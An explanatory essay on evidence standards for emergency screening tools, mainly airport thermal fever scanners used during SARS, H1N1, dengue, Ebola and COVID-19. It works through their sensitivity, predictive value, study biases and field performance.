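# Evidence Standards for Automated Screening Tools Deployed in Emergencies

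## How a screening tool is judged

A screening tool is a device or program that quickly sorts many people into those to let through and those to stop or check further. Airports use such tools to look for fevers and explosives, and hospitals and schools use them to look for infections and guns. In emergencies, governments and institutions have often installed them in public places before anyone knew how well they worked. Medicine has methods for judging how useful a test is, and they apply to an airport screening gate as well as to a blood test.

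Singapore's fever scanner, developed during the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), is an early case. On 3 April 2003, the Ministry of Health asked the Defence Science and Technology Agency, the government's military research agency, for a way to check the temperature of crowds. According to *Mass fever screening device invented in S'pore in 2003 in 1 week* (Lay, 2020), the agency took a thermal imager that the army already owned, brought in the manufacturer, ST Electronics, and held a trial the next day in a hospital emergency department. Fear of infection limited the trial to seven patients with high fever. The team then tried the prototype on passengers from selected flights at Changi Airport, checking it against ordinary thermometers. The scanner went into operation there on 11 April.

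Seven patients are too few to estimate the scanner's detection rate precisely. Even if it had caught all seven, a true rate as low as 59% would still have been compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The engineers used the scanner as a first check. It showed any face at 35.1°C or above in red, and a clinical thermometer reading then confirmed or ruled out a fever. The developers describe this two-step design in *Development and deployment of infrared fever screening systems* (2004). A lower threshold would miss fewer fevers but stop more healthy people. Lay puts the initial false alarm rate at about 16%.

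Eight days from request to operation is fast, but emergencies lead to such schedules. When COVID-19 arrived, engineers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, had the core system of a self-service temperature scanner running in seven days. GovTech (2020) reports that two days after building the prototype, they tried it live on more than 400 visitors to a leisure complex. Screeners also don't always have many options. According to Lay, fever was the only known symptom of SARS, so border officers had nothing else to look for. Scanners are also visible to a worried public. *Limiting The Transborder Spread Of Sars In And Out Of Singapore* (Sadasivan, 2003) lists the airport scanners first among the health ministry's measures against importing and exporting the disease.

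Companies also had cameras ready to sell. By early May 2003 the American manufacturer FLIR Systems had orders for more than 50 from Taiwan and Korea, according to Vision Systems Design's *FLIR Systems cameras help combat SARS* (2003). By November, buyers across Asia had bought dozens of the Singapore systems at about $50,000 each, according to Time's *Fever Finder* (2003). Under this kind of pressure, the trial can also be the roll-out. ICA, Singapore's border authority, announced its first scanners at land crossings as a trial of their suitability, but the same announcement required every traveller to pass through them (*Press Statement on Deployment of Thermal Imaging System at Land Checkpoints*, 2003).

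### The terms, applied to an airport fever scanner

| Term | Meaning | At the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Target condition | What the operator wants to find | Infection with the outbreak virus |
| Proxy signal | What the tool measures in its place | Skin temperature, as a sign of fever |
| Reference standard | The trusted test that checks the tool's answers | A clinical thermometer for fever; for infection, a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material |
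| Sensitivity | Share of people with the target condition whom the tool flags | Infected travellers flagged ÷ all infected travellers |
| Specificity | Share of people without it whom the tool lets through | Uninfected travellers let through ÷ all uninfected travellers |
| Base rate | Share of the people screened who have the target condition | Infected travellers ÷ all travellers |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the target condition | Infected travellers flagged ÷ all travellers flagged |
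| Likelihood ratio | How many times more often the tool flags a person with the condition than a person without it | Sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) |
| Cleared group | The people the tool let through, who seldom take a test, so that missed cases go uncounted | Everyone who walks on to the baggage hall |
| Operational test | A test in the place of use, with the real operators and the real public | Ordinary staff scanning an ordinary queue, while a thermometer or swab checks the answers |
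| Outcome evidence | Evidence that using the tool reduced the harm, compared with not using it | Fewer infections in the country than without the scanner |
| Emergency authorisation | Official permission to use a product on less evidence than regulators normally require, for the length of an emergency | Temporary permission to sell a camera for fever screening |

A screening tool's sensitivity and specificity depend on what it is used to detect. The scanner has one pair of figures for detecting fever and another for detecting infection, and much confusion about such devices comes from quoting the fever figures as if they were for infection.

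Judging a screening tool means answering five questions: whether it measures the proxy signal, whether that signal tracks the target condition, whether the tool works where it is deployed, whether using it reduces harm, and whether the gain is worth the cost and the people wrongly stopped. The order resembles a hierarchy that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991 for medical imaging. The version in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of commercial AI products, has six levels, from whether the software does what it is supposed to do up to how its costs compare with its benefits. Tests often reach the public with evidence from only the lower levels. Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that regulators approve drugs for their effect on patients, while tests for infectious disease often gain approval and wide use on accuracy alone.

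### Does it measure the proxy signal?

A thermal camera uses infrared radiation to map skin temperature, but fever is a rise in core body temperature, which can differ from skin temperature. Sunburn, poor circulation, fever-reducing drugs and the heat and humidity of the room all affect the reading, according to *Thermal Image Scanning for Influenza Border Screening* (Priest, Duncan and colleagues, 2011). The inner corner of the eye follows core temperature well, but *An Overview of Thermal Infrared Imaging-Based Screenings during Pandemic Emergencies* (Perpetuini, Filippini and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that a camera should read it from 80 to 120 centimetres away and nearly head-on, a position that people walking through an arrivals hall do not hold.

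The main source for the size of the error is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of non-contact infrared thermometers and thermal scanners* (Aggarwal, Garg and colleagues, 2020) screened 1,063 records, included 30 studies that had checked infrared devices against conventional thermometers, and pooled 19 of them. Across 11 thermal scanners and 8,312 readings, sensitivity for fever was 81.8% (95% confidence interval 75.8–86.6%) and specificity was 92.3% (82.3–96.9%). Handheld forehead thermometers performed similarly, with a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 92.0%.

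Individual studies varied widely around those averages, with scanner sensitivity ranging from 14.8% to 92.9% and specificity from 31.0% to 99.7%. Twelve of the 19 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one of the four areas that reviewers check, although leaving out the worst of them did not change the pooled figures. The averages probably overstate the scanners' accuracy, because Aggarwal and colleagues took only the result with the best combination of sensitivity and specificity for each device, and several studies had picked their fever threshold after seeing the data. The reviewers say that their estimates may be best-case ones. In studies from outbreaks, scanner sensitivity was 74%. The more recent review *Clinical Use of Infrared Thermography* gives a range of roughly 60% to 90% and adds that many large programmes had no calibration procedure and no validated threshold.

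So a good scanner, used carefully, does detect fever moderately well.

### Does the signal track the target condition?

Suppose 10 of 100,000 arriving travellers carry the outbreak virus. Five of the ten have a fever, and for simplicity nobody else does. Half is a fair guess for COVID-19. About a third of infections cause no symptoms, according to *Thermal imaging for detection of fever* (2021), an evidence check by the COVID-19 Critical Intelligence Unit in New South Wales, and about 78–83% of patients have a fever, according to NCHRAC (2023), an Australian advisory committee on the disease. Together, these figures imply that a little over half of infected people have a fever (two thirds of four fifths). Half may well be too high for travellers, since people with a fever often feel too ill to fly.

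The formula for the positive predictive value is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all travellers whom the scanner flags correctly, and the denominator adds those it flags wrongly. Applying the formula to infection requires the scanner's sensitivity for infection, which differs from the pooled 81.8% for fever. Of 10 carriers, five have a fever, and the scanner flags 81.8% of them, or 4.1 people. It flags the five without a fever at the false alarm rate of 7.7%, which adds 0.4 of a person. The total is 4.5 of 10, a sensitivity of about 45%. Specificity stays at 92.3%.

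| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 7,699 | 7,704 |
| Cleared | 5.5 | 92,291 | 92,296 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

With a base rate of 0.0001, the formula gives 0.058%. About 7,700 travellers face a further check, and about 1 in 1,700 of them carries the virus. A flag is informative, since it multiplies the odds of infection by 5.8 (the likelihood ratio), but the odds started at 1 in 10,000.

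Better sensitivity would hardly help, since even if the scanner caught every fever, only about 1 in 1,430 people flagged would be infected. Raising specificity from 92.3% to 99.1% would bring the figure to about 1 in 220, because nearly everyone in the hall is healthy and the false alarms come from them. Allowing for 500 travellers with fevers from other causes makes little difference to the first stage, where the figure becomes about 1 in 1,800. These fevers matter more at the second stage, when a nurse with a good thermometer can clear the thousands of people without a fever but not those with ordinary fevers. That leaves some 400 people with ordinary fevers and four with the virus, while six other carriers have already left the airport.

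Aggarwal and colleagues count it in the scanners' favour that a person they clear has about a 99.8% chance of not having a fever when 1% of people are feverish. That figure is high mostly because the base rate of fever is low. In the example above, 99.994% of cleared travellers are free of the virus, but clearing everyone without scanning them would be right 99.99% of the time.

In the winter of 2008, Priest and colleagues took a thermal image, an ear temperature, and throat and nose swabs from 1,275 travellers at Christchurch airport in New Zealand. They scored the camera by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen affected person a higher reading than a randomly chosen unaffected one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The camera scored 0.86 for fever and 0.66 for influenza. None of the 30 travellers with influenza had a temperature of 37.8°C or more,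 so even a perfectly accurate thermometer would have missed them all at that threshold.

Twenty-seven of the thirty had influenza B, which causes fever less often than influenza A. The camera would have detected a larger share of people infected with a disease like SARS, whose patients soon became severely ill. But how well fever tracks infection depends on the disease, and nobody knows this early in an outbreak of a new one. The first estimates come from hospital patients, whom doctors often test because they have a fever, so these estimates can overstate how often the disease causes fever.

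### Does it work in place?

*Comparison of Infrared Thermal Detection Systems for mass fever screening* (Tay, Low and colleagues, 2015) reports something close to an operational test, run in February 2014, of the system that Singapore had rushed into service eleven years before. The scanner stood under a sheltered walkway outside a busy military clinic, in air between 25.7°C and 35.7°C, and 430 patients walked past it in single file. Oral thermometers found 34 fevers. The scanner caught 44.1% of them and correctly cleared 99.1% of the patients without fever. Its operators had to judge patches of colour on a low-resolution screen, which they found tiring. A newer model with an automatic alarm caught 89.7% of fevers and correctly cleared 92.0% of patients without fever.

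The researchers also asked the patients whether they thought they had a fever. That question identified 88.2% of those who did, with a specificity of 93.9%. The result may not carry over to a border, because travellers who fear quarantine have a reason to deny a fever that soldiers at a clinic do not. Still, any evaluation should include a comparison with self-reported fever, which takes almost no effort to add.

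Earlier studies often report better performance than screening tools achieve in the field, partly because of two biases in how researchers choose whom to test.

One error comes from applying the reference standard mainly to people the tool has flagged. Suppose the airport in the example gives a PCR test to all 7,704 flagged travellers and nobody else, and finds four or five infections. The records contain no missed cases because no cleared traveller was tested, so sensitivity comes out at 100%, although the true figure is 45%. Specificity comes out at zero, since every uninfected person in the records is a false alarm. Real studies are rarely this extreme, but the error runs in the same direction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a heart scan for coronary artery disease, where the raw data showed a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity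 of 13%. After a statistical correction for the patients who had not had the confirming test, the figures were 65% and 67%.

A programme can estimate how many infections it missed by testing a random sample of the people it cleared and scaling up. If it tests one in a hundred, each infection found counts as a hundred. A rare condition requires many tests. In the example, staff would have to test about 16,700 cleared travellers to expect to find one missed carrier, and test kits are scarce in an outbreak. Programmes therefore tend to report what they caught. By 6 May 2003, Sadasivan said, Changi had screened 70,489 people and sent 58 to hospital, of whom 56 went home cleared of SARS and two remained under observation. He gave no count of infections among the other 70,431. Priest and colleagues, writing eight years later, knew of no published airport study that had tested the travellers a scanner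 let through. Hale, Hoskins and Baker (2012), in *Screening for Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09, Auckland International Airport, New Zealand*, had to estimate the cases missed at Auckland in 2009 from national surveillance data.

The other bias comes from recruiting very ill patients and healthy volunteers and leaving out everyone in between. A scanner can easily tell a patient at 40°C from a rested member of staff, but it has more trouble with a traveller at 37.7°C who has just run for a connection. Singapore's first trial, on seven people with high fever, was an extreme case of this bias. The 2014 test shows why the middle group matters, because every fever that the newer scanner missed was 37.8°C or lower.

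Researchers have used the diagnostic odds ratio to estimate how much such recruitment inflates results. This ratio is the odds that the tool flags an affected person divided by the odds that it flags an unaffected one, and it is about 54 for the pooled scanner figures. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 test studies in which designs that recruited patients and healthy people separately overstated the ratio threefold. Nobody has shown that this holds for the scanners, but if it did, their true ratio would be 18, and at the same specificity their sensitivity would be 60% instead of 82%. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found a larger effect, 4.9-fold, in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the estimate is weak on its own. Only one of the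 487 studies they examined had no design flaw.

Both biases occur in tests of AI. Pavlou and colleagues write that developers often validate a new algorithm first on separate sets of clear cases and clear non-cases because such sets are convenient to assemble. The recent review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes studies that test the software only on nodules that surgeons removed, which leaves out the majority that are not operated on.

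### Does its use reduce harm?

A flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it and the action makes a difference that would not have happened anyway. Claeys and colleagues describe a trial in which emergency departments used a rapid test for respiratory viruses, partly to reduce antibiotic prescribing. Prescribing fell by about 10% overall, but it fell a great deal at some hospitals and stayed level or rose at others, even though all of them followed the same protocol with the same test.

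In his May 2003 speech, Sadasivan made a claim about harm: "we have been able to limit the transborder spread of SARS". His evidence was a passenger flying from Hong Kong to Melbourne. A scanner caught the man's fever during a stop in Singapore, and doctors classed him as a suspected case the next day. If he had SARS, the scanner may have spared Melbourne an outbreak. But Singapore was also tracing contacts, quarantining people at home and collecting health declarations, so one passenger's case cannot show what would have happened without the scanners. That requires a comparison. Researchers in Taiwan made one for dengue fever. Airport scanning found 45% of the feverish imported cases but had no detectable effect on spread within the country, according to the Critical Intelligence Unit's summary.

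A serious objection to demanding this kind of evidence is that it is slow and expensive to gather. Claeys and colleagues note that a randomised trial of a diagnostic test often costs more than a million dollars at a single site, and that nearly half of these trials never recruit enough patients. They see well-designed observational studies as the affordable substitute. A scanner could also have benefits that accuracy figures don't measure, if sick people stay at home because they expect to be scanned. This effect, too, would show up only in a comparison.

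### Is the gain worth the cost and the wrongly stopped?

In the example, the airport stops about 1,700 people for every carrier it finds. Whether that is tolerable depends first on what a stop involves. If it means a minute with a thermometer, the 7,700 stops take about 128 hours of staff time, which a large airport could supply. If it means a trip to hospital, or an armed officer searching a teenager's bag, the same ratio is much harder to accept. Aggarwal and colleagues also count the anxiety of people whom a machine has wrongly marked as ill. These harms have to be weighed against the harm of a missed case, which for a lethal and contagious disease can be large enough to justify a great many false alarms. A fair assessment also compares screening with the best alternative use of the same money and nurses.

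The scanner stops fewer people for each carrier it finds as an outbreak grows. If 1,000 of the 100,000 travellers were infected instead of 10, with half of them feverish as before, it would stop about 18 people for each carrier it found. But countries mostly use border screening in the first weeks, when they hope to keep a disease out and the base rate is lowest.

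## Airport temperature screening from 2003 to 2022

Between 2003 and 2022, airports checked travellers for fever during SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19. Taiwan also screened travellers every day between these outbreaks to find dengue. These diseases differ in how often they cause fever and in how long an infected person feels well before it starts, so comparing the programmes gives a rough idea of when body temperature is a useful sign of infection at a border.

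### SARS, 2003

Canadian officials gave travellers a Health Alert Notice, a card with screening questions. According to *Spring of Fear*, the SARS Commission's report on its public inquiry in Ontario, 1,172,986 people had received one by 5 July 2003. Of these, 2,889 had answered yes to at least one question and gone on to a second check, and none of them turned out to have SARS. *Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases* (Khaksari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists these figures among the results of infrared scanning, but they come from a questionnaire. *Border screening for SARS in Australia* (Samaan and colleagues, 2004) puts the number of people screened in Canada at 6.5 million, probably because it counts more kinds of check, and it also reports no cases.

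*Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* (Bell and a World Health Organization working group, 2004) combined results from Canada, mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Thermal scanners there had checked more than 35 million people arriving from abroad and found no SARS cases. Health declaration forms found four cases in 45.4 million. In Beijing, temperature checks on 13.8 million people entering or leaving the city by air, rail and road picked out 5,097 with a fever, of whom 12 probably had SARS, or about 1 in 425. Beijing had a large outbreak, so the base rate among its travellers was higher.

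*Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005) traces Toronto's outbreak to a traveller who arrived from Hong Kong on 23 February 2003, 17 days before the WHO issued its global alert, so no border check could have prevented it. Canada went on to have 251 probable cases and 43 deaths. Bell's group had data on 72 patients worldwide who had carried SARS into another country, 42 of whom developed symptoms only after the day they arrived. Even perfectly accurate temperature screening of all 72 on arrival could have detected at most 30.

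### Influenza, 2009–10

Early in 2009, a review in the journal *Eurosurveillance* concluded that the studies of airport screening for SARS and dengue had too little data to show how well it detects infections that cause fever, according to CTV News' *Study deems airport temperature screening ineffective*. The H1N1 influenza pandemic began within months, and airports screened travelers without better data.

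Japan's checks were among the strictest. From 28 April to 18 June 2009, quarantine officers at Tokyo's Narita airport screened 441,041 passengers and 30,692 crew members arriving from Canada, Mexico and the United States. They gave 805 people a rapid influenza test, and laboratories confirmed ten cases of the new strain. Khaksari and colleagues list 141 cases the checks missed, so the checks found about 7% of the 151 cases.

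Nishiura and Kamiya (2011), in *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan*, examined nine of the ten cases, leaving out a person who fell ill later in quarantine. Only two of the nine had a temperature of 38.0°C or more on arrival, and five had taken cold medicines that lower fever. Nishiura and Kamiya suspect that the medicines suppressed many fevers, since 94% of confirmed cases in the United States had one. But the American figure includes fever at any point in the illness, whereas the airport took one reading. Of the three Narita patients who had taken no medicine at all, only one had a fever. Nine patients are too few to separate the effects of medicine and timing.

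The scanners stayed in use, and between September 2009 and January 2010 eight of them checked 9,140,435 arriving passengers. Nobody was diagnosed with H1N1, although Nishiura and Kamiya think it likely that substantial numbers of infected people came through. Doctors found 28 cases of malaria, 30 of dengue and 15 of chikungunya, another mosquito-borne virus. The scanners stood between 3 and 19 metres from the passengers, much too far away to measure the temperature at the corner of the eye well. Staff also took the armpit temperature of 1,049 passengers. In this group, the scanners detected 50.8% of those with a fever of 38.0°C or more and correctly cleared 81.7% of those without one. Most of the group were included because a scanner had flagged them, so these two percentages do not apply to arriving passengers as a whole.

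Results elsewhere were similar. Officers in New South Wales flagged 5,845 of 625,147 arrivals and found three of the 45 infected passengers known to have landed. Officers in Auckland flagged 406 of 456,518 arrivals and found four infected passengers, about 6% of the 69 that Hale and colleagues estimated from surveillance data. Khaksari and colleagues label the 45 and the 69 as missed cases, but their percentages are correct only if these are totals. *Exit and Entry Screening Practices for Infectious Diseases among Travelers* (Mouchtouri, Christoforidou and colleagues, 2019) reports that a WHO survey of ten countries counted four confirmed cases per million travellers screened.

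### Dengue in Taiwan

Taiwan has screened all arriving passengers for dengue since 2003 and has the best detection record of any country. According to the yearly figures in Khaksari and colleagues' review, its airports checked about 52 million arrivals from 2007 to 2010 and flagged 48,115, of whom 406 had dengue. Another 502 infected arrivals were identified later, so the scanners found 45% of the known cases, with a yearly range of 40% to 53%. For H1N1, the share was 6 or 7%.

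There were 908 known cases in 52 million arrivals, fewer than two per 100,000, so the base rate does not explain the difference. Mouchtouri and colleagues attribute it mainly to dengue's more severe symptoms, which are easier to notice at an airport. They also point out that Taiwan has permanent screening staff, while other countries set up their checks in a hurry and removed them a few months later. A permanent fever check can also detect diseases other than the one it targets. When Taiwan used its scanners to look for Zika in 2016, it found five people with Zika, missed eight, and found 130 with dengue.

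The 45% figure is probably too high, since people with mild dengue may never see a doctor and so aren't counted as missed cases. The screening also had no detectable effect on dengue's spread within Taiwan.

### Ebola, 2014–16

Ebola seemed a better candidate for temperature screening than influenza, since nearly everyone who catches it becomes seriously ill. In July 2014 a man who already had symptoms flew from Liberia to Lagos and set off an outbreak in Nigeria that infected 20 people and killed eight. In August the WHO advised affected countries to screen departing passengers, and staff in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone began taking every air passenger's temperature at least once and asking about symptoms and exposure.

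*Travel and Border Health Measures to Prevent the International Spread of Ebola* (Cohen, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that staff had screened about 300,000 departing travellers by January 2016 and found no case of Ebola. The final total was above 339,000, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After the screening began, four infected people left on ordinary flights, two to the United States, one to Britain and one to Italy. None had obvious symptoms during the journey.

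All four passed an exit check, but not all of them faced an entry check. The man who fell ill in Dallas landed before the United States began entry screening on 11 October 2014. The other three were health workers returning from the epidemic, and their symptoms were identified only after border screening, according to *Epidemiology and Risk Profile of Ebola Cases Outside Africa, 1976–May 2026* (2026). One of them, who landed in New York that October, had no symptoms at exit screening in Guinea, on the flight or at entry screening. Days later he noticed a fever and reported it to the local health department, as officials had told him to.

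The most detailed record comes from the international airport in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Wickramage (2019), in *Airport Entry and Exit Screening during the Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, counts 166,242 people screened on arrival or departure between September 2014 and February 2016. Staff using handheld thermometers flagged ten people, all of them departing, and the fixed thermal scanners flagged nobody. Five of the ten had mild respiratory infections, and the other five, whom officials stopped from flying, had malaria. The British and Italian patients both passed through the same exit check with temperatures that looked normal. Wickramage traced their health forms and found that both had declared their work with Ebola patients, which was the only information that marked them as high-risk.

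Entry screening in the United States covered about 38,000 travellers and found no Ebola. *Airport Exit and Entry Screening for Ebola* (Brown, Aranas and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first month, when border officers screened 1,993 people and referred 86 to public health officers, who sent seven for medical evaluation. Britain screened 3,388 arrivals between mid-November 2014 and early January 2015, referred 130 and found no cases. Doctors identified Britain's one imported patient on 29 December. Ebola symptoms appear within 21 days of infection, so the patient must have landed during the screening period.

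### COVID-19: the forecast

At the start of February 2020, when China had reported about 20,000 cases, several countries were considering airport checks. Quilty, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, estimated what the checks would achieve by simulating 100 infected travellers, many times over, in four steps:

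1. The program gives each traveller a random incubation period (5.2 days on average) and a random time from first symptoms to hospital (9.1 days on average), using early patient data from China.
2. It picks a random moment for the flight and discards travellers who would be too ill to board by then.
3. It gives 17% of them no symptoms at any point. That figure came from a single family, in which one of six infected members had none.
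4. A scanner at departure catches 86% of travellers with symptoms. After a 12-hour journey, a scanner at arrival catches 86% of the people with symptoms who reach it.

On average, exit screening caught 44 of the 100 infected travellers and entry screening caught another nine. The remaining 46 got through (95% confidence interval 36 to 58). The numbers add up to 99 because of rounding. Entry screening alone would have caught 53.

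A rough calculation by hand gives almost the same answer for the exit check. In the simulation, infected people who develop symptoms are well for 5.2 days and then ill but able to travel for 9.1 days, so about 64% of them have symptoms when they fly. Multiplying that by the 83% of infected people who ever develop symptoms and the 86% that the scanner catches gives 45%.

Quilty and colleagues made assumptions about sensitivity that favoured screening, which they called conservative, and two of their other assumptions also favoured it. First, they assumed that everyone with symptoms had a fever a scanner could detect until the day they went to hospital. Public Health England's *Temperature screening for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* puts the share of patients with symptoms who have a fever at any point between 50% and 87%, and for many of them it comes and goes. Second, they assumed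 that travellers were just as willing to fly with a fever as without one. A model by Gostic and colleagues gave results that were more pessimistic about screening. Even with questions about travel history added, at least 70% of infected travellers got through, because most had not yet developed symptoms.

### COVID-19: the outcome

Okinawa, an island prefecture in south-western Japan, is a good place to check the forecast because nearly all visitors arrive by air, the prefecture ran large and partly free PCR testing centres, and its health officials recorded the home address and travel history of confirmed patients. In *Assessment of fever screening at airports in detecting domestic passengers*, Takayama, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared those records with the screening results from Naha, the main airport.

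From 13 May 2020 to 31 March 2021, scanners at Naha Airport checked 2,971,198 arriving passengers and flagged 572, or 0.02%. Four refused a thermometer reading, and ten of the other 568 had a temperature of 37.5°C or more, the Japanese legal definition of fever. Over the same period, Okinawa confirmed at least 122 infections in people who had recently arrived, 120 visitors and two residents. If all ten feverish passengers had COVID-19, screening detected 8.2% of the infected arrivals (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 14.6%).

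The true share was probably lower. No law required the ten to take a PCR test, and nobody collected their results systematically, so the number of infections found could be anything from zero to ten. The 122 is a minimum, since it leaves out visitors who never took a test or fell ill after going home. The data could also understate the scanners' share, because the ten come from Naha alone and the 122 from the whole prefecture, but this is unlikely to matter much, as Naha is by far the busiest of the airports.

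Takayama and colleagues conclude that the scanners missed more than 90% of infected arrivals, while the 2020 model predicted that entry screening alone would miss 47%. If passengers had also been scanned at their departure airport, the fair comparison is the model's result for infected people who had already passed an exit check, of whom entry screening caught nine in 56, or 16%. The scanners caught fewer than 10%, which is worse than either forecast.

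Symptomless infections explain only a little of the gap. If a third of infected people have no symptoms, instead of 17%, the hand-calculated figure falls from 45% to 37%. The rest must come from scanners missing fevers or feverish people not flying. For the second reason alone to bring the figure down to 8%, infected people with a fever would have to be only about a tenth as likely to fly as those without.

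Between January and September 2020, officers in the United States screened 766,044 arriving travellers, flagged 278 and found nine with COVID-19, according to Khaksari and colleagues. Another 14 infected travellers were identified in other ways, so screening found 39% of the known cases. That share is probably too high. The 23 known infections amount to one in about 33,000 travellers, during a pandemic. An infected traveller was counted only if somebody tested them and linked them to their flight, and passengers whom the screeners had sent for tests were the most likely to be counted. India flagged 151 of 1,587,034 travellers and found no infections. One study covering several countries counted 14 infections found at airports and 257 missed, so screening found 5% of them.

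### What the flag rate shows

Most programmes never tested the people they cleared, but nearly all recorded how many they flagged. That number gives some indication of how the scanners were working.

| Programme | Screened | Flagged | Flag rate | Cases found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, influenza, 2009 | 625,147 | 5,845 | 0.93% | 3 | Khaksari and colleagues |
| Canada, SARS questionnaire, 2003 | 1,172,986 | 2,889 | 0.25% | 0 | SARS Commission |
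| Narita, influenza, April–June 2009 | 471,733 | 805 | 0.17% | 10 | Nishiura and Kamiya |
| Taiwan, dengue, 2007–10 | 52,047,769 | 48,115 | 0.09% | 406 | Khaksari and colleagues |
| Auckland, influenza, 2009 | 456,518 | 406 | 0.09% | 4 | Khaksari and colleagues |
| United States, COVID-19, 2020 | 766,044 | 278 | 0.04% | 9 | Khaksari and colleagues |
| Naha, COVID-19, 2020–21 | 2,971,198 | 572 | 0.02% | 10 at most | Takayama and colleagues |
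| Freetown, Ebola, 2014–16 | 166,242 | 10 | 0.006% | 0 | Wickramage |

At the pooled specificity of 92.3% from the previous section, scanners at Naha would have flagged about 229,000 passengers without a fever. Staff there flagged 572 people in all. Among the studies in Khaksari and colleagues' review that checked infrared devices against a thermometer, the highest specificity for fever was 99.6%, which would still have flagged nearly 12,000 passengers without a fever.

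Setting an alarm to go off less often for healthy people also makes it go off less often for feverish ones. If a scanner's readings for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the pooled sensitivity of 81.8% and specificity of 92.3% put the centres of the curves about 2.3 standard deviations apart. To flag only 0.02% of healthy people, the alarm has to sit about 3.5 standard deviations above the healthy average. This is 1.2 standard deviations above the feverish average, so only about 11% of feverish people would set it off. Real readings will not follow these curves exactly, but the calculation shows that an airport with a flag rate of 0.02% cannot also quote the 82% sensitivity from the accuracy studies.

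The flag rate depended on more than the temperature setting. Naha Airport first set its alarm at 37.0°C, and 75 of 698,231 passengers (0.011%) triggered it. On 15 August 2020 staff lowered the setting to 36.5°C to miss fewer fevers, and the flag rate doubled to 0.022% from then until the end of March 2021. Takayama and colleagues' totals for the period up to March 2022 imply that the scanners flagged only about 12 of the next 3.85 million arrivals, at the same setting and in a year that included Japan's Delta and Omicron waves. The airport on Kitadaito, a small island in the same prefecture, flagged 2.2% of its arrivals. Differences this large suggest that local conditions affected the flag rate, such as the position of the camera, the heat of the building, and whether staff acted on alarms.

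Freetown's total of ten flagged passengers is odd for the same reason. Wickramage cites a specificity of 75% to 99% for handheld thermometers, so staff there should have flagged at least 1,600 people by mistake, in addition to anyone with a fever from malaria, which is common in Sierra Leone. Some passengers may have taken medicine or stayed at home, and staff may have retaken high readings until they got a normal one, without recording the first. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

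### How officials judged success, and what they did not measure

Officials mostly evaluated the equipment and the procedure. Canada tested thermal scanners at the Vancouver and Toronto airports in 2003, and the Public Health Agency of Canada wrote that its report on the pilot was meant to determine "whether one machine is superior to another" and did not address how well the machines detected SARS. In Okinawa, the contractor running the scanners checked them against a handheld infrared thermometer and found no difference. Both devices measure skin temperature, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scanners reflect core temperature.

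The CDC named three goals for its border work on Ebola: preventing international spread, educating and protecting travellers and communities, and keeping trade and travel going. Cohen and colleagues judged that exit screening had "successfully addressed vulnerabilities" of the kind that let a sick man fly to Lagos, and that the American entry programme had succeeded in assessing, educating and following up travellers. The evidence for exit screening is that one passenger with obvious symptoms carried Ebola abroad before it began, and none is known to have done so afterwards. A change from one to zero is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of screening is hard to separate from that of the other measures against the epidemic.

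None of the published accounts above describes testing a random sample of cleared travelers. Their counts of missed cases come from disease surveillance, which misses mild infections, so these counts make the screening look better than it was.

Information on medicines is almost as scarce. The early Narita cases are the only ones here for which it was reported, and nobody had systematically recorded medicines for the 1,049 passengers Nishiura and Kamiya studied later that year.

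Costs are also hard to find. Of the 27 studies that Mouchtouri and colleagues reviewed, only five discussed cost, and none contained a systematic cost-effectiveness analysis. Australia spent about US$50,000 on airport clinic staff for every case of H1N1 influenza it detected. Canada spent 7.55 million Canadian dollars on SARS screening in four months and detected no cases, so a cost per case cannot be calculated. Neither figure shows whether the money prevented any infections.

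### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of airport temperature checks often accept that they find few cases but argue that they help in other ways, such as by discouraging sick people from flying. In Okinawa, only ten passengers in three million had a confirmed fever. If one in a thousand had boarded with a fever, there would have been about 3,000. Strong deterrence could explain the low count, but so could scanners that missed nearly all fevers. The dates on which infected arrivals first felt ill would help to distinguish these explanations, because under strong deterrence nearly all of them would have fallen ill after landing. Mouchtouri and colleagues note that researchers did not establish these dates for all cases.

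Direct evidence also shows that some sick people travel and hide their illness. Five of the nine influenza patients at Narita had taken fever-reducing medicine, although they may only have wanted to feel better. During SARS, some travellers to Taiwan concealed their symptoms because treatment there was cheaper than in Hong Kong. During the Ebola epidemic, some travellers presented passports that did not show where they had been. Harsh consequences may encourage concealment. Takayama and colleagues think that the passengers who refused a thermometer reading at Naha feared having to isolate in the middle of a holiday or business trip.

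Collecting contact details has better evidence behind it. Canada's traveller form is believed to have cut the time to obtain passenger details from weeks to two days. In the United States, health departments used details from entry screening to follow travellers for 21 days after arrival, and quickly identified and evaluated about 1,400 who developed symptoms. None had Ebola, but this kind of follow-up could have found a case, and the New York patient was identified because he was monitoring himself. Such follow-up needs a form and a phone number, and would work just as well without a thermal camera.

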